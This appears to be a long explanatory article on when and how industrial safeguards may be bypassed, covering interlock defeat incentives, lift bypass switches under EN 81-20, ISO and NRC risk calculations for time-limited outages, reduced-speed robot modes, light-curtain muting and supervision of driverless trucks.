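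The details support ISO's decision to assess each task separately. On one conveyor, workers bypassed the interlocked enclosure to clear jams but not for weekly cleaning or preventive maintenance. Haghighi and colleagues list 45 incentives for bypassing it to clear jams, including a poor view, slower work and easy access to the means of defeating the interlock. In another factory, the list for adjusting a coating machine has only two incentives. Bypassing made the work easier, and the job was impossible with the guard in place. The shorter list is no less serious, because the worker has no other way to do the job.

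At the end, the practitioners answered yes-or-no questions about the tool, such as whether it was easy to use and helped prevent bypassing. On average, 82% of the answers were yes. That is encouraging, but the factories had volunteered and were already familiar with the problem, and a researcher guided the practitioners through the work. The study did not measure whether bypassing became less common afterwards.

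The tool's "probability levels" also predict less than their name suggests. In the published results, workers already bypassed every safeguard rated "high" or "significant". Safeguards that nobody bypassed were rated "moderate" if there were incentives to bypass them and "low" if there were none. The ratings are useful for deciding which machine to fix first, but a follow-up study would be needed to show whether the "moderate" safeguards are the next ones workers bypass.

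The practitioners recommended involving operators and managers, because a safety specialist who doesn't run the machine has to guess at some of the incentives. This is good advice for any version of the method. Operators will be more honest if they won't be punished for admitting they taped a switch.

### How lifts got an official bypass

Sometimes the reason for disabling a safeguard can't be removed. For example, a lift has electrical contacts that prevent it from moving normally unless its doors are closed and locked. If a contact fails, the lift stops working. A simple way for a mechanic to find the faulty contact is to bridge part of the circuit with a wire and see whether the lift will move. If the mechanic forgets to remove the wire, the lift may later carry passengers with a door open.

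LEIA's *Shorting Wires* (2018), a safety sheet from the British lift industry association, reports that uncontrolled use of these wires has caused serious accidents, some involving users of the equipment. LEIA allows the wires only when there is no alternative. It bans homemade ones and recommends a brightly coloured lead about a metre long, which is hard to overlook. Mechanics must never bridge the landing door locks and the car door contacts at the same time, and they must account for every wire before they leave. Some companies have them loop the wire through their vehicle keys so they can't drive off without it.

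These precautions are sensible, but most rely on a mechanic's memory at the end of a job. EN 81-20, a European standard for new lifts that fully replaced its predecessor in 2017, requires a built-in device for bridging the door contacts. The trade magazine Elevator World's *EN 81-20’s Impact on Elevator Door Detectors* explains that the device is meant to stop people from deliberately bypassing the safety circuits with improvised shortcuts. Mechanics still sometimes need to bridge a contact, so the standard gives them a safer way.

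Dennis Major, a lift consultant, lists the limits on the device. According to Major, in *EN 81:20/50 as a Key Driver for Technological Innovation*, it must:

- switch off normal control, so that the lift can't answer passengers' calls
- allow movement only under inspection or recall control, which a mechanic operates directly
- make it impossible to bridge the car door and landing door contacts at the same time
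- set off an audible alarm in the car and a flashing light underneath whenever the car moves in this state
- have a clear label, show whether it is active and resist accidental use.

*Manual EN 81-20* (2016), from the manufacturer NEW LIFT, describes a bypass switch that the mechanic turns with a key. It has one normal position and three bypass positions, one each for the door locks, the car door contacts and the contacts on manual doors. Because the switch can be in only one position at a time, the mechanic can't bypass two circuits at once. The controller also records each use in its error list.

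The standard also deals with mechanics who bridge the door contacts with a wire anyway. When the car stands at a floor with its doors open, the door contacts should be open too. If the controller detects a closed circuit, something is probably bridging it. The lift manufacturer Sodimas notes in *EN 81-20 and EN 81-50* that this check can keep the lift out of normal service. Somebody would then soon notice a forgotten wire, because the lift would not run.

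The device applies several of LEIA's rules automatically. For example, turning the switch takes the lift out of passenger service, so mechanics no longer have to remember to do it. The wires are still in use, though. LEIA updated its sheet in 2018, after the new standard had taken full effect, and many older lifts have no such switch.

### Does an official bypass make disabling normal?

An official bypass might teach people to regard safeguards as optional. They may then use it unnecessarily, or become less careful about safeguards that have no official bypass. The IFA survey gives some support to this concern. In the survey, 21.3% of respondents had seen a machine manufacturer's staff defeat safeguards while installing or servicing a machine. Some of these staff explained how to do it, and some machines arrived with spare actuators. DGUV warns that employees may take such behaviour as encouragement.

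A machine can run normal production with a fitter's spare actuator in the switch, so the company benefits for as long as the actuator stays there. But a lift can't carry passengers while the mechanic's switch is in a bypass position, so the building's owner will want it back to normal as soon as possible. This gives people a reason to end the bypass even if they have stopped worrying about the danger.

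Workers may disable a safeguard even when they are refused an official bypass. In the 2006 study, they had already found unofficial bypasses on the machines that offered no safe way to do the job. Banning those bypasses without providing an alternative would mostly have led workers to hide them better.

But the objection is right about any bypass that allows normal production to continue. Using a key to disable the gate switch while the robot runs at full speed still defeats the safeguard, whoever holds the key. People would probably use the key more and more often, and signing for it could become as automatic as clicking "yes" on an AI agent's approval prompts.

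Even when a bypass is well designed, the employer should record what people use it for. Forty entries in a month for the same jam would be a good reason to repair the gripper or rebuild the conveyor.

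## Estimating the risk of running without the function

When nobody can remove the reason for a bypass, someone has to estimate how much danger the bypass would add. An employer can use machine designers' standard procedure for estimating risk. The procedure helps to show how serious the loss of a safety function would be, but not how long the function may stay off, which depends largely on how often it has to act.

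### The ISO 12100 procedure

The procedure comes from ISO 12100, whose 2010 edition is still current. According to IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, two drafts of a new edition failed in votes, and a third came out in August 2026. The Italian website Certifico reports that voting on it closed on 15 September. IBF describes the third draft as essentially an editorial revision, so an assessment that follows the 2010 edition shouldn't need much rework.

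The delay matters more to manufacturers in the EU. Certifico warns that the 2010 edition is not harmonised under the Machinery Regulation, so following it may not give them a presumption of conformity when the regulation starts to apply in January 2027. An employer deciding on a bypass can use the procedure either way. IBF reports that the third draft includes a note that the standard can apply to existing machines.

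The assessor starts by setting the limits of the machine, describing how people use it and can be expected to misuse it, the space it needs, how long its parts last and who may come near it. The limits can be much narrower for a bypass. For the slipping gripper, they might cover one technician inside the fence for twenty minutes, with a colleague watching from outside.

Next, the assessor lists the hazards within those limits. The gripper could crush the technician's hand, the arm could strike her, or a part could fall on her foot. The list has to cover normal running and malfunctions, including the gripper's existing fault. The assessor then estimates the risk from each hazard and evaluates whether it needs reducing. If it does, the assessor chooses a measure, checks that it hasn't created a new hazard, and repeats the steps.

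ISO requires the risk estimate to cover tasks for which people have to suspend a protective measure, so the manufacturer should have assessed any such task it could foresee. If the manual doesn't mention a task, the manufacturer may never have assessed it, and the employer has to assess it from scratch.

Four factors go into the estimate:

- **Severity.** The assessor considers the worst harm that can realistically occur, even if it is unlikely. For the technician that is a crushed hand, although a bruise is more probable.
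- **Exposure.** This depends on why people need to enter the danger zone, how often they enter, how long they stay and how many of them there are.
- **Probability of the event.** The arm might move when she doesn't expect it, because of a technical fault or somebody's mistake. Reliability data and accident records can help here.
- **Chance of avoiding harm.** A skilled person who sees a slow movement coming and has room to step back may escape injury. A sudden movement in a tight corner gives her much less chance.

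The last three factors together determine how probable the harm is. ISO warns against treating an absence of accidents as a sign of low risk. It also tells designers to allow for the relatively low reliability of measures that depend on training, work organisation or protective equipment. These are often the measures that replace a guard during a bypass.

The risk estimate doesn't have to be a number. ISO accepts that many assessors lack the data or resources to produce one, and it advises putting effort into reducing risk rather than estimating it with absolute precision. This is good advice for most jobs inside a robot cell, because slowing the arm helps the technician more than refining the estimate.

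### What the performance level shows

Designers also have to decide how reliable each safety function must be. ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, defines five performance levels, from a (the lowest) to e (the highest). A function at level a may fail dangerously as often as once in 10,000 hours. The limit is once in a million hours at level d and once in ten million hours at level e.

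The designer can find the level a function requires with the standard's risk graph, a decision tree with three either-or choices. A "serious" injury is one that is normally irreversible, including death.

| Possible injury | Exposure to the hazard | Avoiding the harm | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Rare or short | Possible under some conditions | a |
| Slight | Rare or short | Scarcely possible | b |
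| Slight | Frequent or long | Possible under some conditions | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | Scarcely possible | c |
| Serious | Rare or short | Possible under some conditions | c |
| Serious | Rare or short | Scarcely possible | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | Possible under some conditions | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | Scarcely possible | e |

The risk graph has no separate branch for the probability of the hazardous event, but the required level may drop by one if the designer can justify rating that probability as low.

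The designer makes these choices as if the safety function did not exist, to find out how much protection it has to supply. The required level therefore also roughly describes the risk of running the machine with the function off. If a function requires level e, then without it people would be exposed, often or for long periods, to a serious injury they could hardly avoid. Someone who wants to disable a function can look up its required level in the machine's documentation to see how the designer rated that risk.

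The gate switch on the technician's cell requires level d because the possible injury is serious and, although she goes in rarely, she could scarcely avoid the arm at production speed. If the arm moves slowly while she is inside, she can probably get out of the way, so the rest of the protection needs only level c. But the controls that keep the arm slow must meet level d, because if they failed she would face the arm at full speed.

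Keeping a bypass short has little effect on the graph's result. At best, it changes the exposure from "frequent or long" to "rare or short", which lowers the required level by one. A ten-minute bypass and a two-hour bypass may well get the same rating. To set a time limit, the employer has to count demands, meaning the events in which the function has to act.

### Three days without a rarely needed function

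Suppose a pump fills a tank at a chemical plant, and a separate safety function shuts off the pump if the level gets too high. The sensor for this function has broken, and a replacement will take three days to arrive. The figures that follow are illustrative.

The normal level control lets the tank overfill about once in ten years, which makes 0.1 demands a year. The safety function fails on 0.5% of demands. In normal running, the number of unprotected demands (those on which the function doesn't act) is:

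0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year, or one in 2,000 years

During the bypass, every demand is unprotected. Three days are 72 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so the expected number is:

0.1 × 72 ÷ 8,760 = 0.0008, or about one chance in 1,200

Strictly, one should subtract the unprotected demands that would have occurred in those three days anyway, but they are too few to change the result. The general formula is:

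added risk = (rate with the function off − rate with the function on) × time off

The three-day bypass adds a risk of 0.0008. The risk in normal running is 0.0005 a year, so the bypass adds as much risk as about 1.6 years of normal running.

The plant could post an operator at the tank to watch a separate gauge and stop the pump by hand. If he fails one time in ten, the added risk drops to 0.00008, about the same as the risk from 60 days of normal running. That might well be acceptable if the alternative is shutting down the plant, which can be dangerous too.

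The result depends heavily on the bypass ending on time. A forgotten bypass that lasts a year without the operator adds 0.1 unprotected demands, about as many as 200 years of normal operation. The risk from repeated bypasses also adds up. With a three-day bypass every month, a plant has about twenty times its normal risk over the year, even though each bypass looks modest by itself.

### One hour without a function in constant use

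Suppose a mobile robot carries boxes around a warehouse day and night. Its laser scanner stops it when somebody steps into its path, which happens twice a day. In normal operation, the scanner fails to stop the robot for someone in its path about once per million hours, roughly the border between performance levels c and d.

A supervisor wants to switch off the scanner for an hour because a dirty lens keeps causing nuisance stops. At two demands a day, or 0.083 an hour, the bypass adds about a one in twelve chance of an unprotected demand. At the normal rate of one unprotected demand per million hours, the same risk would take 83,000 hours, or about nine and a half years, to build up.

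| | Tank's high-level function | Robot's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | 0.1 a year | 2 a day |
| Time off | 72 hours | 1 hour |
| Added unprotected demands | 0.0008 | 0.083 |
| Equal to normal running for | 1.6 years | 9.5 years |
| The same, with a measure that fails one time in ten | 60 days | 11 months |

The comparison with normal running is easy to grasp, but it can mislead because it depends on how reliable the function normally is, not on how often it is needed. If the tank's safety function failed on only 0.05% of demands, the same three-day bypass would carry as much risk as 16 years of normal running instead of 1.6, although the chance of an overflow during the bypass would be the same. An employer who looked only at the number of years would be stricter about bypassing the more reliable function.

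The chance of a demand during the bypass therefore matters as well. The tank will most likely not need its safety function during the three days, whereas the robot will almost certainly meet somebody within a day. To keep the expected number of unprotected demands as low as in the tank example, the supervisor could switch off the scanner for only about 35 seconds, which is hardly long enough to do anything useful.

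A time limit can thus justify bypassing a function that is rarely needed, but seldom one in constant use. Posting someone beside the robot with a stop button doesn't help enough, because a person who fails one time in ten is a poor substitute for a scanner that fails about once in 83,000 demands. The supervisor would do better to reduce the demands, for example by closing the aisle so that nobody can get in, which cuts the demand rate almost to zero. If the problem is a dirty lens, he can stop the robot and clean it.

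### What the calculations assume

Both examples assume that demands come at the same average rate whether or not the function is off, but often they don't. Technicians replacing the sensor may accidentally disturb the tank's normal level control and cause a demand. If demands were ten times as frequent during those three days, the added risk would be ten times as high, equal to about 16 years of normal running. The best time for a bypass is when nothing else unusual is going on.

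The operator's one-in-ten failure rate applies only if his failures are independent of what caused the demand. If his gauge uses the same faulty sensor as the level control, he will see a normal level while the tank overflows. The scanner example also depends on somebody noticing a failed scanner after the first missed demand and taking the robot out of service. Otherwise, more unprotected demands follow.

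An unprotected demand may not injure anyone. The person in the robot's path may jump aside, and a spill may run into a basin. The chance of escaping injury is roughly the same whether a function is bypassed or running normally, so this has little effect on a comparison between the two. But it greatly affects a comparison between the tank and the robot, because a spill of boiling acid and a bump from a slow cart each count as one unprotected demand, despite the difference in severity.

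It isn't always obvious which example a function resembles. Standards for control systems usually set the boundary between low and high demand at once a year, but some machine functions designed for high demand rarely act. IEC TS 63394 (2023), a guideline for such control systems, covers these "rarely activated" functions but not low-demand operation in the strict sense. For a bypass decision, the employer needs the actual machine's demand rate rather than the category its designer chose.

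### How the US nuclear regulator sets the time

The United States applies the same formula to nuclear power plants. A plant's licence states how long it may run with a given piece of safety equipment out of service, for example 72 hours or 7 days. If the repair takes longer, the plant usually has to shut down. An operator who wants more time can apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and support the request with a risk calculation.

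NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.177, explains how to do this. The central figure is the incremental conditional core damage probability, or ICCDP, which is the added probability of damage to the reactor core from a single outage of the equipment:

ICCDP = (core damage frequency with the equipment out of service − normal core damage frequency) × duration of the outage

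Both frequencies account for the average time that other equipment is out of service. A second figure, ICLERP, uses the same formula with the frequency of a large early release, a major escape of radioactive material before people nearby have had time to evacuate.

For a one-time extension, the limits usually quoted are an ICCDP of one in a million and an ICLERP of one in ten million. Both limits are ten times higher if the plant takes effective compensating measures. Anyone applying the test should check these figures in the current edition, NRC's *Regulatory Guide 1.177, Revision 2* (2021). The details may change again, because NRC has proposed to modernise its reactor regulations more broadly.

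A hypothetical plant has a normal core damage frequency of 20 in a million per year, which rises to 50 in a million per year when one of its emergency diesel generators is out of service. The difference is 30 in a million per year, and 14 days are 0.038 of a year, so a 14-day outage has an ICCDP of 1.15 in a million, slightly over the limit. A seven-day outage would have an ICCDP of 0.58 in a million, well under the limit.

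The operator who needs all 14 days could look for compensating measures. NRC suggests testing the remaining generator before taking the first one out of service, and restricting other work on backup equipment while it is out. The operator has to assess the change first without the measures and then with them, and explain how each one enters the calculation. Measures that the plant already takes credit for don't count again. If someone was already on duty at the tank to watch the level, the plant couldn't count this as a new measure during the bypass.

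For reactors, NRC also warns against relying too heavily on procedures and training, or on high reliability figures based on optimistic assumptions about them. This agrees with ISO's warning about organisational measures for machines such as presses and robots.

The formula covers one piece of equipment and assumes the rest of the plant is in average condition, which is never exactly true. If the second generator fails while the first is disassembled, the risk at that moment may be many times higher than the calculated figure. NRC therefore expects the operator to identify such dangerous combinations beforehand and rule them out. Since nobody can foresee every combination, it also expects a continuing programme to check the state of the plant as other equipment fails or goes in for maintenance. NRC also asks whether operators schedule voluntary outages for times when bad weather is forecast.

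A factory can use this part without calculating anything. Before bypassing the tank's high-level function, a worker can check whether another bypass is already active on the same tank.

The limits are harder to use elsewhere because they apply to damage to a reactor core, and one in a million has no special meaning for a crushed hand. Nuclear plants also have detailed models of how their equipment can fail, which few factories could afford. Even with these models, NRC doesn't accept requests based on the risk calculation alone. The operator must also show that the plant still complies with current regulations, keeps sufficient safety margins and has more than one line of defence.

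### Are the numbers good enough?

Critics of such calculations object that the inputs are often guesses. In a report that predates the current guide, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objected strongly to the assumptions in nuclear risk studies. It said analysts assumed that plants always met safety requirements, although plants reported more than a thousand violations each year. It said analysts also assumed that workers made far fewer mistakes than operating experience showed, and that reactor pressure vessels could not fail, although embrittlement had forced the Yankee Rowe plant to close.

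Errors of this kind mostly point the same way, towards a risk that looks too low. They don't average out.

NRC says that uncertain inputs have relatively little effect on calculations about outage times. The causes of an accident are much the same whether the equipment is in or out of service, so the same errors tend to affect the risk in both cases. NRC bases this on earlier sensitivity analyses, in which analysts varied the assumptions to see how much the result changed.

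The reply is only partly convincing. Suppose the tank's level control fails twice as often as the plant believes. The bypass still carries as much risk as 1.6 years of normal running, because both risks have doubled. But the chance of an unprotected demand during the bypass has also doubled, from one in 1,200 to about one in 600. An error that affects both risks has little effect on a comparison between them, but it carries over in full when a risk is compared with a fixed limit, such as NRC's.

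Calculating with a range is better. If the plant doesn't know whether the tank overfills once in three years or once in thirty, the three-day bypass adds between 0.00027 and 0.0027 unprotected demands. Management doesn't need to know the true figure if it would accept the higher one. If it would accept only the lower one, it needs better data or a shorter bypass. ISO asks assessors to record the uncertainty of any data they use, and NRC has separate guidance on the uncertainties in nuclear risk studies.

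The conclusion about the scanner would hold even with a much larger error. If somebody stepped in front of the robot only once in ten days, instead of twice a day, an hour without the scanner would still add about five times as much risk as the three days at the tank. Rough numbers are therefore good enough to reject that bypass. They are less useful in close cases, and this kind of calculation can't settle much when failure rates are unknown, as they are for most AI agents.

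### People change their behaviour

The demand rate was measured while the function was working, and people may behave differently once it is off. Those who know about the bypass may be more careful. A technician who has disabled a gate switch herself will probably watch the arm, at least for the first few minutes.

Others may not know that the scanner is off. Warehouse staff who have seen the robot stop for them hundreds of times may no longer look before they cross the aisle. That habit was fairly harmless while the scanner worked, but now the two people a day who step into the robot's path are those least prepared to jump aside. The calculation therefore underestimates the number of injuries, even though it gets the number of demands right.

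Supervision can also become less reliable over time. An operator who has watched a steady gauge for two days may stop paying attention on the third, while the plant's safety still depends on him. A failure rate of one in ten may be a fair estimate for his first hour but far too low for his fiftieth. A bypass also makes people do unfamiliar work. The NRC asks applicants to consider new human errors, for example when a plant moves maintenance from a shutdown to normal operation and different staff do it.

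No formula estimates this risk well. An employer can assume a higher human failure rate than seems fair, relieve the person on watch every couple of hours, and put up a barrier to keep out people who don't know about the bypass. The employer should also allow for the bypass lasting too long, since the German study from 2006 found that safeguards often stay off after the job is done. The employer should therefore not assume in the calculation that a time limit will be kept if it depends on somebody's memory.

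### Adjusting the figures to get a yes

People usually calculate the risk of a bypass because they already want the bypass. In the diesel generator example, the 14-day outage failed the test at 1.15 in a million. If the analyst lowers the core damage frequency during the outage from 50 to 45 in a million per year, the result falls to 0.96 in a million and the outage passes. An honest analyst could easily defend a 10% change in one input, and may not notice that he looked for an error only after he got an unwelcome answer.

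This is a serious problem, but supervisors can also persuade themselves that a bypass is safe without calculating the risk, and then they leave no record for others to check. A written calculation at least shows which input has to be true for the bypass to be acceptable. Under the policy behind the NRC's guide, the supporting data should be publicly available for review where appropriate.

Independent review is the usual remedy. The NRC reviews the operator's request and has no production target to meet. In a factory, the reviewer could be a safety engineer from another department. The reviewer shouldn't report to the person who wants the bypass, and it helps if they see the inputs before the result. The employer can also set the demand rate and the failure rates before a breakdown, so that anyone who wants to change them during one has to explain why.

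Review works less well when everyone in the company wants the same answer, so some limits have to apply regardless of the calculated risk.

### Limits that don't depend on the result

ISO requires the emergency stop to be available at all times, as described earlier, even though the arithmetic alone would make it one of the easiest functions to justify switching off. Suppose people on a production line press it in a real emergency once in five years. An hour without it would then add a chance of about 1 in 44,000 that someone would need it while it was off, far lower than the figure for the tank.

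An engineer can count how often people have pressed an emergency stop, but the count is little help in estimating the unforeseen dangers that the button is partly there for. Similarly, the NRC says it requires several lines of defence at nuclear plants because they protect against unknown ways of failing, which no risk study can include.

The revision of ISO 12100 has prompted a dispute over how firm such limits should be. The drafts define "tolerable risk" as the level that people accept in a given context, according to society's current values and at least in line with the law. France objects to how the standard uses the term. IBF Solutions' *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026), a set of slides that IBF attributes to the French labour ministry, argues that one of the standard's diagrams would let manufacturers stop at a tolerable risk without taking the risk-reduction steps that the Machinery Regulation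 requires. Manufacturers might then accept risks they could have reduced.

The definition already requires compliance with the law, so a manufacturer who used the diagram in this way would be misreading it. But France has a point, because a busy designer may look at the flow chart and never read the definition. According to IBF Solutions, the third draft keeps the diagram unchanged, and France had said it would vote against any draft that didn't deal with the problem.

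An employer can make the same mistake with a bypass. If he calculates that three days without the high-level function are tolerable, he might decide that he doesn't need the operator at the tank. But he should still post the operator if practicable, since this cuts the added risk by nine-tenths and takes only a few shifts.

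## Working with a safeguard suspended

Suppose a technician can't see through a window or on camera why her robot's gripper drops parts. To find out, she has to stand beside the robot while it moves, with the gate switch suspended. Section 1.2.5 of Annex III to the EU Machinery Regulation sets the conditions for an operating mode that allows this.

The European Union treats such modes as an exception. Manufacturers must build machines so that people can adjust, repair and clean them while they are stopped, and the regulation refers to section 1.2.5 only where technical reasons prevent this. Automated machines also need a connection for diagnostic equipment. The technician should use it first, because a recording of the gripper's air pressure may reveal the fault while she is still outside the fence.

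### The four conditions

When a machine has to run with a guard open or a protective device disabled, its mode selector must bring about four conditions at the same time.

While a safeguard is suspended, all other operating modes have to be off. Otherwise a colleague at the main panel, seeing an idle robot and an unfinished batch, could start production while the technician is standing next to the arm.

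Hazardous functions may run only while a technician holds down a control. If she trips over a cable, she will probably let go, and the robot will stop. Unlike an emergency stop, this control doesn't depend on anyone noticing the danger.

The functions may run only in reduced-risk conditions, usually at low speed, and the mode must prevent hazards from linked sequences, in which one movement sets off the next. During production, for instance, the conveyor may start when the gripper closes. The technician would be watching the gripper's fingers and would not be prepared for the conveyor to start behind her.

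Finally, acting on the machine's sensors, whether accidentally or deliberately, must not set off a hazardous function. Otherwise, the technician might lean in with a torch and cover the sensor that detects a new part, and the robot would swing round to fetch it. Some people deliberately hold a part in front of a sensor to move the robot on to its next step, which saves time but makes the hold-down control pointless.

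Meeting three of the four conditions isn't enough. A robot that stops when the operator releases the control may still stop too late if it is moving at production speed. A slow robot without a hold-down control may keep pushing after it has trapped someone's arm.

### The technician's robot

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, contains most of the practical details. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the finished cell, including its fence, gripper and conveyor.

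According to ANSI, the American standards institute, part 1 calls for a mode selector that locks in each position and allows only one mode per position, such as a key switch. The technician turns it to manual reduced speed and puts the key in her pocket. Manufacturers may use access codes instead, but the key suits this job better because a colleague who knows the code might change the mode while she is inside.

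She takes the teach pendant into the cell, because the regulation requires that she be able to control the parts she is working on from the place where she adjusts them. The pendant has an enabling device, a switch that permits movement without starting it. She needs a separate control to make the arm move. Leuze's *Control functions*, a guide from a sensor manufacturer, describes a type with three positions:

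1. Released: the robot can't move.
2. Pressed to the middle: the robot can move if she also operates the start control.
3. Pressed all the way: the robot stops.

The third position stops the robot if a frightened operator clenches the switch instead of letting go. A switch that stopped the robot only on release would keep it running. When the operator relaxes their grip, the switch passes back through the middle position, but the robot can't move again until the switch has been fully released. Leuze also says enabling devices should be designed so that people can't easily circumvent them, for example by requiring a release before each new machine cycle. A taped-down switch would then permit one cycle at most.

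IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of ISO's robotics committee, gives the default requirements in part 2. The reduced speed may not exceed 250 millimetres per second. The speed limit and the enabling function each need performance level d, while the emergency stop needs only level c, which permits up to three times as many dangerous failures per hour. This makes sense because the technician relies on the slow speed and the enabling device throughout the job, but on the emergency stop only if something else goes wrong.

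A designer may depart from these levels after a more comprehensive risk assessment. IBF Solutions calls the annex that contains them informative, but the standard's table of contents marks it as normative. Treating the levels as binding is safer unless the additional assessment supports different ones.

A fault in the ordinary controls could make the robot speed up, so programming it to move slowly isn't enough. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft with two of the automation company's safety specialists, explains that the speed of Class II robots needs safe monitoring in this mode. Class II includes almost all industrial robots. Class I is for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, and IBF Solutions reports that level b is usually enough for their controls.

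### What slow movement achieves

Assume that half a second passes between the moment the technician releases the switch and the moment the arm stands still. If the arm kept its full speed until the end, it would travel:

distance = speed × 0.5 seconds

| Speed | Where it applies | Travel after release, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 33 mm/s | Leuze's limit for linear axes in setup mode | 17 mm |
| 83 mm/s | Leuze's limit for linear axes when an operator intervenes by hand with an enabling device | 42 mm |
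| 250 mm/s | Reduced speed of an industrial robot | 125 mm |
| 2,000 mm/s | An assumed production speed | 1,000 mm |

The figures are upper bounds for a half-second stop because the arm slows down during that time. If it braked evenly from the start, it would travel half as far. But a fast, heavy arm may need more than half a second to stop, so the last row could be too low for a real robot. The technician also has to react before she releases the switch. If that takes one second, the arm travels up to 375 millimetres in total at reduced speed and three metres at production speed.

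Leuze's lower limits show that 250 millimetres per second isn't safe for every machine, and it isn't safe for every part of this one either. The gripper's fingers may have only 30 millimetres to close. At 250 millimetres per second they close in about an eighth of a second, before anyone can react, so the enabling device can't protect a hand that is already between them. Reduced-risk conditions for the gripper therefore have to include another measure, such as a lower gripping force or a distance piece that keeps her hands away.

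When she has finished, she leaves the cell, closes the gate and checks that nobody is inside before she turns the key back. Changing the mode shouldn't make the robot move. Under the regulation, a significant change in operating conditions requires someone to deliberately operate a control, except in automatic operation when the change creates no hazard.

Manufacturers can use the robot standard to show that a cell meets EU law, though the law is about to change. The EU listed both parts of the standard as harmonised on 7 September 2026, but IBF Solutions notes that the listing is under the old Machinery Directive. ISO's table matching the standard to the law also refers to that directive. Anyone who sells a cell after 20 January 2027 should check whether the standard has since been listed under the new Machinery Regulation.

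### If the fault appears only at full speed

The fault may not appear when the machine moves slowly. A part that slips from the gripper because the arm brakes hard in production will probably stay in place at 250 millimetres per second. Other faults appear only after forty minutes of automatic running, and nobody can hold an enabling switch in its middle position for that long.

If the four conditions can't all be met at once, the regulation requires the mode selector to activate other protective measures "designed and constructed to ensure a safe intervention zone". It doesn't list these measures. To protect the technician, the manufacturer might install a strong transparent screen inside the fence and a monitored limit that stops the arm before it reaches her side of the screen. A painted line and an instruction to stay behind it wouldn't qualify, because the selector can't activate them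 and they don't stop the arm.

The wording leaves a lot to the manufacturer's judgement, so two manufacturers could reach different conclusions about the same robot. DGUV's flow chart for watching a running process is meant for such cases.

Part 1 of the robot standard also covers a manual high-speed mode, but the regulation's conditions still apply to anyone inside the fence, and an arm moving at two metres per second is hard to describe as a reduced risk. The technician should use that mode from outside the fence with the gate closed. If she still can't see the gripper, buying a high-speed camera to mount on the arm is probably better than adding a new mode.

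### Letting a pallet through but not a person

The four conditions protect someone who has to be near a moving machine. Muting, by contrast, suspends a safeguard only while no person should be at risk. The robot keeps running at production speed and nobody holds down a control, so the protection depends entirely on the system distinguishing a pallet from a person.

In a packing cell with a light curtain across its exit, the designer can put two sensors inside the cell, just before the curtain, so that an outgoing pallet covers both before it breaks the beams. The control system suspends the curtain only if both sensors respond within a set interval of each other and the conveyor is running outwards. Someone walking in from outside breaks the beams before reaching the sensors, so the robot stops.

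If the pallet is 1.2 metres long and moves at 0.2 metres per second, it takes six seconds to pass through the curtain. A person walking at DGUV's assumed 1.6 metres per second could cover 9.6 metres in that time, so the pallet itself has to block the way in while it passes.

Muting a light curtain to let a pallet through often fails because the pallet doesn't block enough of the opening. If there is a half-metre gap beside the pallet, a worker can slip in while the curtain is off. An empty pallet may be low enough to step over. The designer can narrow the opening with fixed guards, but mustn't leave a gap where the pallet could crush someone against the frame. For low loads, the system can mute only the lower beams and leave the upper ones working.

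Badly placed sensors cause other failures. If they are outside the cell and close together, a person's body or a cleaning trolley may cover both and switch off the light curtain. A worker who discovers this can use it to enter the cell. Requiring the sensors to respond in the right order helps, as does placing them out of reach.

The pallet may also stop halfway through. If muting lasted until the pallet cleared the sensors, the curtain would stay off until someone noticed, so muting needs a time limit slightly longer than a normal passage. When the time runs out, the curtain has to work again, and the robot stops because the pallet is still blocking the beams.

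Somebody then has to get the pallet out while the curtain is interrupted. ISO's standard for robot cells covers muting and overriding in separate clauses. The distinction is useful here because overriding starts with a person's decision after something has gone wrong. A sensible arrangement lets the worker move only the conveyor, only while holding a switch, and only from a place where he can see that nobody is in the opening.

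### Driverless trucks at loading stations

The robot standard doesn't cover the mobility of robots mounted on driverless trucks or other mobile platforms. For autonomous mobile machines in general, the regulation requires an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around its edge, equipment on the machine that detects people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment.

To collect a load, a truck that relies on detection must drive up to a conveyor until the two almost touch. Its laser scanner would normally detect the conveyor as an obstacle and stop the truck too early, so the control system switches to a smaller detection field near the station.

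ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, treats places where the truck can't fully protect people as hazard zones. The site has to mark these zones, and the truck has to make up for its reduced detection, mainly by moving slowly and giving a warning. A truck that enters at 0.3 metres per second and needs half a second to stop moves at most 150 millimetres after it detects someone.

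Low speed doesn't help much if the scanner can't detect the person. Someone standing between the truck and the conveyor is in the most danger, because they can't step back. The station needs enough clear space for a person to escape, or a barrier that keeps people out while the truck approaches. A pressure-sensitive bumper can add protection if it stops the truck before the force becomes harmful.

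The truck must also use the smaller field only at the station. If it miscalculates its position and switches fields in a busy aisle, it may travel at full speed while detecting people only at close range. The system therefore has to verify the truck's position reliably before shrinking the field, and it should link the smaller field to the lower speed so that neither can occur without the other. This differs from a supervisor shrinking the field to avoid nuisance stops, because the manufacturer has assessed the smaller field for use at the station and the control system restores the full field as soon as the truck leaves.

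The detection field can become too small without anyone changing it. ZVEI's *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), a white paper from the German electrical manufacturers' association, gives the example of a burst pipe that floods the truck's route. The scanner still works, but the truck needs more distance to stop on the wet floor than the scanner covers. A remote supervisor who looked only at the scanner's status would see nothing wrong.

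### What a remote supervisor may do

Section 3.2.4 of Annex III limits remote control of autonomous mobile machines. Where relevant, a machine must have a supervisory function that sends the supervisor information and alerts. The supervisor can use it only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The function must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational.

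If a warehouse robot keeps stopping because of a dirty scanner lens, Section 3.2.4 does not allow the supervisor to switch off the scanner and drive the robot from his office. The camera picture he would depend on may be delayed or miss a person behind a shelf, so someone has to go to the robot.

The regulation defines supervision as "non permanent", so the supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time. But if the supervisory function is inactive, the machine must not be able to operate. The information and commands therefore have to be available even when nobody is looking at the screen. If the supervisory system for a fleet of trucks were down overnight for an update, the operator would have to leave the trucks parked.

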